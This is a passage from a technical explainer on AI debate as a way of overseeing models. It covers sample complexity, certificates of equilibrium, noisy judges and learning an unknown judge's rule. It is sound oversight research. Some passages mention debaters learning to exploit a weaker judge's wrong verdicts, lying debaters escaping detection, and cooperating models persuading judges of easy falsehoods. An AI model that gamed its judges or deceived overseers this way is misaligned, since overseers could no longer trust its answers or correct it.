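The number of repetitions is close to the lowest possible for this kind of argument. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound by treating Bob and the judge as one checker, who sees Alice's entire tree of sub-claims and can consult human judgement m times. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, there is another set of human judgements that reverses the overall answer but changes the checker's chance of accepting Alice's argument by at most m/ρ^d. The checker can detect the change only by consulting one of the changed judgements, which is unlikely if m is small. A checker that is right 95% of the time in both cases must therefore consult human judgement at least 0.9ρ^d times, which is 922 when ρ = 4 and d = 5.

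The bound assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different, because otherwise one answer could settle many of them. It also treats human judgement as a black box, so the only way to learn what a person would say is to ask. Bob's predictions of human answers count as consultations too, so the bound doesn't mean that people have to answer 922 questions. The simple protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* needs only one human judgement, but the debaters would have to work through all 8.2 billion claims. Li and colleagues conclude that any large improvement would have to use some knowledge of how people reach their judgements.

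## How many judged debates each model needs

The lower bound of 922 consultations applies to checking one answer after the debaters have learned to argue. Learning requires much more judging, because debaters start without knowing which statements win and find out only from the verdicts. The sample complexity of a debate is the number of judged debates they need to come within a stated distance of equilibrium. It grows with the number of situations each debater can tell apart. Hiding moves shortens training because debaters can tell fewer situations apart, but it makes a finished strategy much harder to check.

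### A bound that counts information sets

Bai, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, gave algorithms that learn a two-player zero-sum game on a tree in about

(XA + YB)/ε²

games. X and Y are the numbers of information sets of the two players, and A and B are the numbers of moves they can choose from in each. XA therefore counts every pairing of a situation that the first debater can recognise with a statement it could make there, and the debater has to learn about all of them.

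The distance ε is the sum of what each debater could still gain by changing its strategy. Suppose the honest debater wins with probability 0.60 but could raise this to 0.64, and its opponent could cut it to 0.54. Then ε is 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10. The distance is squared because the average of n noisy verdicts typically has an error proportional to 1/√n, so halving ε takes four times as many debates.

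In the simpler of the two algorithms, the debaters play each other repeatedly. Each keeps a probability for every statement it could make in every information set. After a loss, a debater lowers the probabilities of the statements it just made. The reduction is larger for statements it rarely makes, since it has few other chances to learn about them. The algorithm also corrects for some statements leading to many more later situations than others.

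The bound follows from each debater's regret while learning, which is the number of extra debates it would have won by playing the best fixed strategy against the same opponents. After T debates, the regret is at most about √(XAT) for one debater and √(YBT) for the other. Dividing the sum of the two regrets by T gives the distance of their average strategies from equilibrium. Setting this distance equal to ε and solving for T shows that the number of debates needed is proportional to (XA + YB)/ε².

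### Four statements with ten options each

Suppose a debate has four statements, two from each debater, and each debater always chooses from ten possible statements. If the debaters take turns and see every earlier statement, the first speaker has one opening position and 100 positions after two statements, for a total of 101 information sets. The second speaker has 10 positions after the first statement and 1,000 after the third, for a total of 1,010.

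If the debaters write simultaneously in two rounds, each has one information set in the first round and 100 in the second, one for each possible pair of first-round statements. If neither ever sees what the other writes, each has one information set in the first round and ten in the second, because it knows only its own first statement.

| Format | X | Y | XA + YB | Debates at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
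| Visible turns | 101 | 1,010 | 11,110 | 1,111,000 |
| Two simultaneous rounds | 101 | 101 | 2,020 | 202,000 |
| Neither sees the other's statements | 11 | 11 | 220 | 22,000 |

The last column ignores constant and logarithmic factors. All three formats have the same 10,000 possible transcripts, so the reduction in judged debates comes entirely from what the debaters cannot see. A debater that cannot tell 100 positions apart needs to learn only one reply for all of them.

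However, the formats are different games with different values. In the interview debate, where each side has one statement and two options, simultaneous writing reduces XA + YB from 6 to 4. It also raises the honest debater's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6 if they would otherwise have spoken first, and it forces both sides to randomise. A shorter training run can lead to a less useful equilibrium. In a four-round prime-counting debate where Bob has to name each half blind, a lying Alice is already within 0.1 of optimal play, so training to that accuracy would not stop her from lying.

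A smaller ε requires more judged debates, but the 1/ε² formula can overestimate how many, because that rate applies to verdicts that are close to a coin toss. In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a lying Alice might lose only one debate in 1,024, so an ε small enough to rule out lying would make 1/ε² more than a million. A few thousand debates are enough, however, because a single loss exposes a lie.

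### Conditions on the bound

The full bound also includes the factors H³, where H is the number of steps in the game, and the logarithm of 3H(XA + YB)/δ, where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. If each debater's two statements count as two steps and δ is 0.05, their product is about 113 for the visible format. This raises the 1.1 million debates in the table to about 125 million, times a constant that Bai and colleagues do not specify.

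Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games*, reduced H³ to H and proved that no algorithm can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors, if the number of moves differs between information sets. This is the realistic case for debate because some positions leave more to argue about than others. Their count replaces XA with the total number of moves over all the first player's information sets. But in their experiments, the old and new algorithms performed about equally well.

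Both algorithms require advance knowledge of which information sets can follow which. For a debate with a fixed list of statements, this follows from the rules. Fiegel and colleagues also give an algorithm that works without this knowledge, but its bound on the number of debates is larger by another factor of H.

The bound assumes perfect recall, so the algorithms' guarantees do not cover cross-examination.

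Bai and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same form, a constant times (XA + YB)/ε². Every algorithm therefore needs at least this many plays on some game. Many games of the same size are easier, for example if most statements are obviously bad.

The guarantee covers the average of all the strategies a debater used during training, not the last one. The difference matters when statements are simultaneous, because the latest strategies may keep cycling while the average settles. To play the average strategy, the organisers can pick one saved version of the debater at random before each debate and use it throughout. Developers who train a neural network normally keep only the latest version.

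Learning a good final strategy takes more games than learning a good average strategy. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves this for players who move simultaneously, learn independently and see only their own results. In that setting, the average strategy's distance from equilibrium shrinks like t^(−1/2) after t games. According to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026), the best possible rate for the latest strategy is t^(−1/3) in expectation, or t^(−1/4) with high probability. Leaving aside the size of the game, getting within ε = 0.1 of equilibrium at these three rates takes about 100, 1,000 and 10,000 games.

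The same paper gives an algorithm whose latest strategy reaches t^(−1/2) if each player learns the other's move after every game. In debate training, the organisers have the whole transcript, so they can supply this information even if the debaters write their statements simultaneously. Neither result covers games with several rounds.

### Checking a solution when every move is visible

Visible moves make training longer by this count, but they let people check a solution from a small part of the tree. Suppose that in the four-statement debate the judge always gives the same transcript the same score, and someone proposes a strategy for each debater. Checking how much the first speaker's strategy guarantees takes 100 transcripts, which cover one opening, all ten replies, one third statement for each reply, and all ten last statements. Checking the second speaker's strategy takes another 100,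 which cover all the openings and all the third statements but only one reply to each. The two sets share the transcript in which both debaters follow their strategies, so 199 of the 10,000 transcripts are enough.

Knuth and Moore derived this number in 1975 in their analysis of alpha-beta search, which chess programs use to skip moves that cannot affect the result. In the interview debate with the honest debater speaking first, suppose the organisers know that argument B guarantees 0.4. Once they learn that attack Y limits argument A to 0.3, they can skip the transcript with A and X, which leaves three of the four. If the judge only names a winner and always gives the same verdict on the same transcript, the four-statement debate needs 100 transcripts, because it is enough to check the strategy of the side that can force a win.

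Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, study how far this extends to hidden moves. Their certificate consists of part of the game tree, limits on the payoffs in the rest, and a pair of strategies. Anyone can use it to calculate how far the strategies are from equilibrium without exploring the rest of the tree. With alternating visible moves and no chance moves, a tree with N endings has an exact certificate of about √N positions. In games where both players move once and simultaneously, each player can come close to equilibrium by randomising over a few moves, so these games also have small certificates, though only approximate ones.

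Between these cases, some games have no small certificate. Zhang and Sandholm's example is repeated matching pennies, where one player sees the other's past choices but keeps its own hidden. A certificate with a small error must include nearly the whole game tree. Intuitively, this is because both players have to keep randomising in almost every round, so play can reach almost any ending. In their experiments, however, some large games with hidden information had very small certificates, so checking a game with hidden moves does not always take much computation.

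### When the judge is noisy

When a judge may decide either way, a single verdict reveals little about a transcript. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of verdicts needed. If the judge sides with the honest debater with probability p, the honest debater's share of wins in n independent verdicts differs from p by η or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nη²).

Suppose the organisers want estimates within 0.05 for all 10,000 transcripts, with at most a 5% chance that any estimate is further off. They need ln(400,000)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 2,580 verdicts per transcript, which is 25.8 million in total. They then run backward induction on the estimates. The resulting strategies are within 0.1 of equilibrium, because each debater's guarantee is off by at most 0.05. This simple method has a better explicit guarantee than the method above that needs 125 million debates, but it requires the organisers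 to be able to put any transcript before the judge.

Checking proposed strategies on 199 transcripts takes fewer verdicts. But the estimates have to be twice as precise, because sampling errors can make a perfect solution look worse than it is, and the organisers then have to allow for the same errors again. Estimates within 0.025 require about 7,190 verdicts per transcript, or 1.4 million in total.

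The 25.8 million verdicts would also be enough for the simultaneous formats, since the transcripts are the same. But the organisers can settle each position separately only when moves are visible. The best last statement after a given exchange is then the same however the debaters reached that exchange, so once the organisers know it, they can stop sampling the other nine statements.

Hidden information prevents this. In the bluffing example, if Alice bluffs in 10% of the debates in which her evidence is bad, about 91% of her claims are true, and Bob should concede. If she bluffs in 50% of them, two-thirds of her claims are true, and he should challenge. Bob's best reply depends partly on what Alice does in positions he cannot distinguish from the actual one, so no number of verdicts on what happens after the claim can determine it.

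### Spending verdicts where they matter

Organisers can greatly reduce the number of judged debates they need by using earlier verdicts to choose the next transcript. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Best Arm Identification* (Kaufmann and Koolen, 2017) presents algorithms for finding the best first move in a game with visible moves and noisy results.

1. For each transcript judged so far, calculate a range that very probably contains the true chance of winning.
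2. Pass the ranges up the tree. At the honest debater's turn, take the highest lower limit and the highest upper limit among the next positions. At the opponent's turn, take the lowest of each.
3. Pick the opening that currently looks best and its strongest rival, and choose whichever has the wider range.
4. Follow the most promising moves for each side from that opening to the end, and ask for a verdict on that transcript.
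5. Stop when the rival could be better by less than ε.

The number of verdicts needed depends on the gaps in value between moves. In the interview debate, with the honest debater speaking first, A is worth 0.3 and B is worth 0.4. Attack X on argument A leaves the honest debater with 0.9, so the algorithm needs few verdicts to find that the opponent would never choose it. Most of the verdicts go to comparing Y after A with X after B, because these two transcripts decide the values of the openings. In the formula for the main part of the total, they contribute 100 units each, while A followed by X contributes fewer than 3 and B followed by Y about 6.

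Kaufmann and Koolen tested the algorithms on 10,000 random trees, each with three moves, ten options per move and 1,000 endings. They drew each ending's chance of winning at random between 0 and 1. Finding an opening within 0.01 of the best, with at most a 10% risk of error, took about 142,000 verdicts on average, compared with 2.25 million for an earlier algorithm. Using Hoeffding's inequality to estimate every ending precisely enough would take about 198 million. The savings are this large partly because random trees contain many clearly bad moves. Debates between strong debaters would probably be closer.

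Their lower bound for debates of two statements resembles the 199 transcripts of the noiseless case. When the permitted risk of error is very small, an ideal algorithm would concentrate on all the replies to the best opening and the strongest reply to each other opening. With ten options for each statement, those are 19 of the 100 possible transcripts.

Skipping transcripts can also make a bad opening look better than it is. This happens when an algorithm stops considering the strongest reply to the opening but keeps the opening itself. For instance, without attack Y, argument A would seem to win 90% of the time. *ε-Good Action Identification in Fixed-Budget Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Li, Nguyen and Jun, 2026) studies two-move games in which the number of samples is fixed in advance. Its algorithm avoids this error by discarding an entire opening when the evidence against it is strong. The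 probability of choosing a bad opening falls exponentially as the number of samples grows, but this guarantee does not match the best lower bound the paper proves.

Researchers cannot always start a game from the middle, as these methods require. A follow-up paper, *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020), gives a method that produces certificates from complete plays alone. After t plays, the certified distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to √(log t/t), and Zhang and Sandholm prove that no method with such guarantees can do better. Their proof uses a game with a single choice, between a move that wins exactly half the time and another that wins slightly more or slightly less often. Debates between language models are easy to start in the middle, because the organisers can give the models any partial transcript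 and ask them to continue.

### One statement and no hidden information

A debate with one statement and no hidden moves can need as many verdicts as a long debate or one with hidden moves. Suppose each debate starts with a question drawn at random from 1,000 unrelated ones. A debater sees the question and makes one of ten statements, and a noisy judge decides whether the debater wins. The opponent makes no choices.

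This game has perfect information, but it still has XA = 10,000 question-statement pairs. It takes on the order of 100 verdicts to distinguish a statement that wins 60% of the time from one that wins 50%, and what the debater learns about one question does not help it with another. The debater therefore needs on the order of a million verdicts to come within 0.1 of the best strategy on average.

Statisticians call this problem a contextual bandit, and Bai and colleagues point out that its known lower bound gives another proof that learning takes on the order of XA/ε² games in the worst case. So the number of verdicts can be large even when nothing is hidden. Longer debates are also multiplied by the number of questions. The visible format had 11,110 pairings for a single question, so 1,000 unrelated questions would give about 11 million, and the simple formula would give 1.1 billion debates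 at ε = 0.1.

### Debates in which positions repeat

A debate tree treats every history as a different position, even when the history no longer matters. In the prime-counting debate, what happens next depends only on the range in dispute and the count Alice has given for it. A Markov game treats all histories that lead to the same situation as one position, which can make the game much smaller. The players see the current position and may take turns or move simultaneously.

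For simultaneous moves, the number of samples depends on how the algorithm learns. An algorithm that first estimates where every pair of moves leads needs a number proportional to A × B, which is 100 when each side has ten options. *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2020) cites another algorithm, Nash V-learning, that in a slightly different setting needs a number proportional only to A + B, which is 20 in the same example. For a single simultaneous round, XA + YB also equals A + B.

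Turn-based games have a clearer advantage when a learner has only a fixed archive of past games, such as transcripts of old debates with their verdicts. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (2022) gives a guarantee for this setting that is the best possible for turn-based games. With simultaneous moves, the guarantee has an extra factor of AB, partly because the equilibrium may be mixed. The paper leaves open whether a better method could remove that factor.

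These comparisons hold the number of positions fixed, which favours visible turns. Replacing one simultaneous round with two visible statements gives the second speaker ten positions instead of one, which raises XA + YB from 20 to 110.

### Why language models need another method

These counts are unusable for debates in ordinary language. A debater that writes 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 can produce 10^60 strings. Even if only one in 10^40 made sense, 10^20 statements would remain, and a debate of four statements would have 10^80 possible transcripts. Almost every position in training would be new to the debaters, so a separate probability for each statement in each position would be useless.

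Training therefore uses a neural network whose weights apply to every position. A verdict on one debate changes how the network argues in others, which helps if the debates have something in common. *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (2020) proves a bound for a simplified version of this idea, in which a list of d known features describes the positions and moves. The bound depends on d instead of the number of positions. If the players take turns, each update only has to find a largest or smallest value, but if they move simultaneously, the algorithm has to solve a small game at every step. No one knows a short list of features that would describe arguments, so this bound can't be used to calculate how many debates a language model needs either.

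Human verdicts are the scarcest resource, so Irving and colleagues propose training a second model to predict them, with people judging only a fraction of the debates. They expect this model to need less data than the debaters, because their method assumes that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. The organisers can test the model by comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same debates.

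The debates are also needed mainly during training, since a trained system has to give only its opening answer, although it could simulate a debate privately to improve it. Kaufmann and Koolen's algorithms find a good opening, which takes fewer verdicts than learning a good reply in every position. But whether an opening is good depends on how it holds up against replies, so a system that had never learned to refute lies could not learn which opening answers to avoid.

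### What self-play achieved in Stratego

A recent result from the board game Stratego suggests that self-play, in which a system trains by playing itself, can handle far more hidden information than the worst-case bounds would allow. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways, and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) built Ataraxos, a system that beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

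Ataraxos trained on 163 million games against itself, at a cost of a few thousand dollars. In Stratego, each player has at least one information set for every arrangement of its own pieces, so XA is more than 10^33, and the formula would give more than 10^35 games at ε = 0.1. Ataraxos used fewer by a factor of about 10^27. A network can apply what it learns from one arrangement to many similar ones.

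The training method deals with the cycles that hidden information can cause. Early in training, Ataraxos changes its strategy in large steps, while a penalty keeps it from becoming too predictable. The researchers then reduce both. When they reduced the penalty too quickly, the system improved fast at first, then stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. Because the step size is controlled, Ataraxos does not have to average its old strategies. During a match, a separate network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and Ataraxos tests moves against many plausible arrangements.

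Beating people does not show how close a strategy is to equilibrium. The match was a reasonable test because Niemeijer had 20 games to look for weaknesses and Ataraxos did not adapt to him, but a specially trained opponent might find weaknesses that he missed. Stratego also has exact rules, so the researchers' simulator can update millions of boards per second and always identify the winner, while a debate needs a judge. If people spent ten minutes on each of 163 million debates, the judging would take about 13,600 working years of 2,000 hours. A debate system trained on that scale would have to get nearly all its verdicts from a model, and the debaters would learn to win under that model's verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

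## Learning when the judge's rule is unknown

Most formal results about debate assume that the debaters know how the judge decides. Irving and colleagues prove their PSPACE theorem for optimal play against a fixed program H that both debaters can predict perfectly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* lets the debaters look up what a person would say about any small question, and treats this as knowledge the models have from pre-training or gain during self-play. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a protocol succeeds if Alice answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium. None of these results explains how debaters learn what convinces the judge.

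If the debaters don't know the judge's rule, the game has incomplete information even when every statement is visible. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* describes a politician who listens to two economists and could announce that examples from countries with seven-letter names will impress him more. The number of letters is irrelevant, but the rule favours the economist with more examples, who is more likely to have one that qualifies. The rule can influence which examples the economists choose only if they know it.

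### Ignorance that both debaters share

If neither debater knows whether the judge is an engineer or a recruiter, we can treat the judge as chosen at random at the end of the debate, which makes the debate a game of perfect information. This no longer works if the same judge decides several debates, because the first verdict is evidence about who the judge is.

Suppose the judge decides two debates about interviewing Eve. The honest debater speaks first in both, and the chances of winning are the same as before. In the first debate, the best moves are still argument A and then attack X. The honest debater wins with probability 0.9 if the judge is the engineer and 0.2 if it is the recruiter, or 0.55 on average.

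- If it wins, the probability that the judge is the engineer rises from 0.5 to 0.82. In the second debate, the opponent switches to attack Y, which leaves the honest debater with 0.64.
- If it loses, that probability falls to 0.11, and the honest debater switches to argument B, which wins with probability 0.4.

The honest debater's average chance of winning the second debate is 0.53, slightly less than the 0.55 it would have if nobody had learned anything. The first verdict changes both debaters' best moves because they don't know the judge's rule. Irving and colleagues argue that using information from past debates does not change optimal play, because each debate is a separate zero-sum game. Their argument holds if the debaters know the rule.

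Both debaters have heard the same statements and the same verdict, so they always hold the same beliefs about the judge. Backward induction still works if each position includes those shared beliefs, and neither debater has to randomise. Hidden moves are different because one debater knows something the other doesn't and has a reason to conceal it.

Game theorists model the shared case as a repeated game with symmetric information. In *Zero-sum repeated games* (2013), neither player knows the state of the world, and both receive the same public signal, which includes both players' moves. *On values of repeated games with signals* (2014) proves that games with such a signal have a value under very general conditions. The theory of games in which one player knows more goes back to reports Aumann and Maschler wrote for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the early 1960s.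 According to *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015), even the simplest case is "very nontrivial". Two copies of one model that train on the same verdicts are closer to the symmetric case.

### A game too large to write down

An earlier approach to learning treats debate as one very large table. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) let each debater choose from N possible arguments, and the table gives the debater's reward for every pair of arguments. The debaters play this game T times. In *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, a talk on the same work, Hazan (2023) suggests that N might be 2^1000 or more, which is far too many for standard learning algorithms.

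Chen and colleagues therefore assume an oracle, a stand-in for a capable AI model, that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has played so far. But an earlier lower bound shows that an efficient learner with such an oracle can still have a regret of about √N, which is 2^500 in Hazan's example. A player who always gives the best reply to the past is predictable, and in matching pennies a predictable player keeps losing. A smooth oracle avoids this by adding a random amount to each argument's past total before picking the highest. Regret over T games then grows only as √(T ln N). With N = 2^1000, ln N is about 693, so average regret falls to 0.1 after roughly 69,000 games, ignoring constants.

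Chen and colleagues give an algorithm with the same bound for internal regret, which measures what a player could have gained by replacing one particular argument with another wherever it was used. Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, extend this to swap regret, which allows a different replacement for every argument. They assume that there is an unknown set of r good arguments, such as the grammatical and relevant ones, each of which earns more than any argument outside the set, whatever the opponent says. Their algorithm keeps a short list of arguments and adds the oracle's best replies to it. These replies are always good arguments, because any good argument would have earned more than a bad one. Swap regret then grows as √(T r³ log r), compared with √(T N log N) for the classical method. With ten good arguments, average swap regret falls to 0.1 after about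 230,000 games, ignoring constants.

In a zero-sum debate, low regret of the simplest kind is enough to reach equilibrium. Swap regret matters more when the debaters' interests are not exactly opposed. Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about good arguments may be too restrictive outside settings like debate.

Both papers make the strong assumptions that the judge's table of rewards never changes and that after each game a debater learns how every possible argument would have scored against the opponent's. A real debater gets a verdict only on the argument it made. The oracle can also search all these rewards in a single step. Both papers measure success by convergence to equilibrium, so they don't show that the equilibrium answer is true.

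Chen and colleagues tested whether randomness improves debate, using GPT-3.5 as both debaters and the judge on 100 questions about texts that the judge couldn't read. They added noise to the judge's scores, made the debaters sample their statements, or did both. The judge chose the right answer more often in all three versions than in the control, but only the combined version's improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.045, one-tailed). This is weak evidence because they tested three versions on so few questions.

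### Learning from one verdict at a time

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who must learn the judge's rule from verdicts alone. They argue that an AI system's advantage over people probably comes from what it has learned about the world, not from an ability to perform arbitrarily hard computations, so a theory of debate should explain how debaters learn. In their protocol, Alice proposes answers and Bob opposes them.

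1. A yes-or-no question arrives.
2. Alice gives an answer.
3. Alice and Bob take turns making arguments, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The judge applies its rule to the question and the transcript and announces a verdict, yes or no.
5. The true answer stays hidden, and the next question arrives.

The debaters know a list of possible rules but not which one the judge uses. Under every rule on the list, each question has exactly one answer that Alice can defend against every possible reply. In the model, that answer counts as true. A mistake is a debate in which Alice's opening answer is false, whatever the verdict. Counting mistakes is stricter than measuring regret or distance from equilibrium, because Alice can win a debate with a false answer if Bob replies badly.

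### Why regret limits mistakes

Alice loses a debate when the verdict differs from her answer, and otherwise Bob loses. Suppose they hold T debates, and in U of them Alice gives the true answer with arguments that win whatever Bob says. Bob can't avoid losing those U debates.

Alice could have won every debate if she had known the rule, so her regret is simply her number of losses. Bob's regret is his number of losses minus U. Lechner and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes is at most the sum of the two regrets:

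- Alice's answer is true in each of the U debates, so she makes at most T − U mistakes.
- Exactly one debater loses each debate, so T equals Alice's losses plus Bob's losses.
- Therefore the number of mistakes is at most Alice's losses plus Bob's losses minus U, which is the sum of their regrets.

Both regrets matter. If Bob rarely exposes false answers, Alice can have no losses and still be wrong every time.

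### A Bob who agrees with everything

Lechner and colleagues illustrate this with a single repeated question. Alice has two possible arguments, one of which is decisive, and Bob replies "yes" or "no". Neither debater knows the true answer or which argument is decisive.

| Alice's argument | Verdict if Bob says yes | Verdict if Bob says no |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | True answer | True answer |
| Other | Yes | No |

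Alice starts with a random combination of answer and argument. She keeps it as long as she wins, and after a loss she drops it and picks another at random. This strategy minimises her expected number of losses in the worst case, which is 1.5.

Bob can't use worst-case losses to choose a strategy, because Alice might give the true answer with the decisive argument every time, and then every strategy may lose all T debates. By this standard, always agreeing with Alice is as good as any other strategy. But if Bob always agrees and Alice starts with the false answer and the weak argument, she wins every debate and never changes either one. She starts this way with probability 1/4, so the expected number of mistakes is at least T/4. Alice may also reach the same combination after losing once, which brings the expected number to about T/3.

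If Bob minimises his worst-case regret, he does better by contradicting Alice every time. He then wins every debate he could have won, so his regret is zero. Alice loses with every combination except the true answer and the decisive argument, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5. A direct count gives exactly 1, because each of the two combinations with the false answer has an even chance of coming up before the right one.

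The result is about how to compare strategies and doesn't show that rewarding debaters for winning fails. The agreeable Bob loses debates that he could win by contradicting Alice, so ordinary training would probably teach him to contradict her if he ever tried it. The risk that he stays agreeable is greatest if he stops exploring early.

### Opposed and cooperating debaters

Low worst-case regret does not guarantee learning either. In another example, one special question may come up many times, and every other question comes up only once. The judge always answers the special question correctly, whatever the debaters say. The debaters know that the answer to every other question is no, but Alice has to choose between two arguments for "no", and only one of them survives Bob's reply. Which one survives varies unpredictably from question to question.

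Alice therefore loses, on average, half of her debates on the other questions, even though all her answers are true. No strategy can guarantee her an expected regret below T/2. If Alice always guesses at random on the special question, her regret is also at most T/2, so this strategy counts as optimal. Yet if the special question comes up every time, she makes T/2 mistakes on average. Two debaters who cooperate to minimize false answers would make at most one mistake, because the first verdict reveals the answer.

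This is much weaker evidence against opposed debaters than it appears. Alice could remember the first verdict on the special question while still competing with Bob. She would then make at most one mistake and have the same worst-case regret. The mistakes come from a standard of optimality that ignores how she does on easy questions, not from her competition with Bob.

A cooperating pair can always act out a debate between opponents, so cooperation can't do worse than debate in this model. But the model assumes that the pair wants to give true answers. The organisers can't reward the pair for avoiding mistakes, because nobody sees the true answers during training. They can reward only verdicts, and a pair sharing that reward would do best to persuade the judge of whatever is easiest to prove, or to let each other's false claims stand. In debate, the opponent's role is to catch those claims.

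*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a cooperative protocol based on mediation and compares it with debate on three sets of expert-level questions. It studies how well a weak judge can evaluate stronger experts, not whether the experts would stay honest if trained on the judge's verdicts.

### The debate learning dimension

For cooperating debaters, Lechner and colleagues measure exactly how hard a list of possible rules is to learn. Their measure, the debate learning dimension, is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on a pair that doesn't randomise. The adversary chooses the questions and verdicts, but its verdicts must always fit at least one rule on the list.

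The dimension is defined using trees in which each node holds a question and the verdict on the previous debate, and each branch is a possible answer and transcript. The score of a path through a tree is the largest number of Alice's answers that can be false under a rule that fits all the verdicts on the path. The value of a tree is the lowest score of any of its paths, and the dimension is the largest value of any tree. If the dimension is finite, the best non-random strategy makes at most that many mistakes, and no such strategy can guarantee fewer. If it is infinite, there is no limit on the number of mistakes.

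In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the true answer after each guess, and the corresponding measure is the Littlestone dimension. In debate, the pair may never find out which of its past answers were false, so it has to track how many mistakes it would have made under each rule that remains possible.

Suppose one question comes up repeatedly and there are 80 possible arguments. The judge either always says no, or says yes whenever one particular argument appears in the debate. Alice and Bob each make one argument per debate, so a cooperating pair can test all 80 in 40 debates. If Alice alternates between answering yes and no during those 40 debates, she makes 20 mistakes, and afterwards she knows the answer. The dimension of this example is 20.

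Cooperation has an advantage here. Opposed debaters would test only one new argument per debate, because the debater arguing for no would avoid any argument that might convince the judge of yes. Testing all 80 arguments would therefore take 80 debates.

This example also shows that debaters learn little from a yes-or-no verdict. If the judge explained what evidence would have been convincing, the search might end after one debate. Other models let the judge give scores, but Lechner and colleagues use only binary verdicts. They also assume that the debaters have a complete list of the judge's possible rules, which nobody could write down for a human judge.

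### What wrong verdicts cost

Now suppose that the judge can misapply its rule in up to k verdicts. In ordinary online learning, the learner then makes at most about k mistakes, plus smaller terms. Lechner and colleagues show that in debate the number of mistakes can grow like k times the dimension.

In the example with 80 arguments, suppose an adversary can turn ten yes verdicts into no. An argument that fails ten times may still be the convincing one, so the pair has to test each argument eleven times. This takes 440 debates, and Alice makes 220 mistakes if she alternates her answers. The general proof shows that no strategy can keep the expected number of mistakes much below 200. So ten wrong verdicts in 1,000 debates can lead to about 200 wrong answers. If the pair instead received the true answer after each debate, with ten of these answers reversed, it could follow the majority so far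 and make at most 21 mistakes.

For any list of rules with dimension d, Lechner and colleagues also give a randomised strategy that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average. The pair runs 4k copies of its best strategy for a judge who never errs, and Alice gives the answer that most copies favour. One randomly chosen copy supplies the arguments, and only that copy sees the verdict. Since the judge errs at most k times, at most k copies receive a wrong verdict. Whenever Alice is wrong, at least 2k copies are wrong, and at least k of those have never received a wrong verdict. The chosen copy is one of them with probability at least 1/4. Each copy can be both chosen and wrong at most d times before it receives a wrong verdict, so Alice makes at most 4 × 4kd = 16kd mistakes on average.

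This guarantee is useful only for very reliable judges. With d = 20, it allows 320 mistakes for each wrong verdict, so it is vacuous if more than one verdict in 320 is wrong. A majority of five independent judges who are each wrong 5% of the time would be wrong about 0.12% of the time, and the guarantee would still allow Alice to be wrong in 37% of debates. The strategy might do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does. The analysis covers only cooperating debaters, so the effect of wrong verdicts on opposed debaters remains an open question.

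The damage depends on which verdicts are wrong. If 1% of verdicts were wrong at random, the pair would probably see the convincing argument succeed the first time and could test it again. The damage in the example is large because an adversary reverses exactly the verdicts that matter. But errors at random times can also make learning impossible if they are frequent and always favour the same wrong answer. In another of Lechner and colleagues' examples, the right answer is the same for every question, and three of the four possible pairs of arguments lead the judge to it. If the judge also gives the wrong verdict in a third of debates, whatever the arguments, each verdict is right with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The verdicts then reveal nothing, and Alice's answers are wrong half the time however long training lasts.

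Human errors are unlikely to be random. People tend to misjudge particular kinds of argument, and debaters rewarded for winning have an incentive to find those arguments. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which training with a weaker judge made models more accurate at mathematics but also taught debaters to exploit the judge, and they suggest panels of different judges as a remedy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether debate lets a weaker judge assess answers more accurately in domains where researchers can verify the answers. Average accuracy measures how often the judge is wrong, but the researchers would also need to check whether its errors favour the arguments debaters learn to make.
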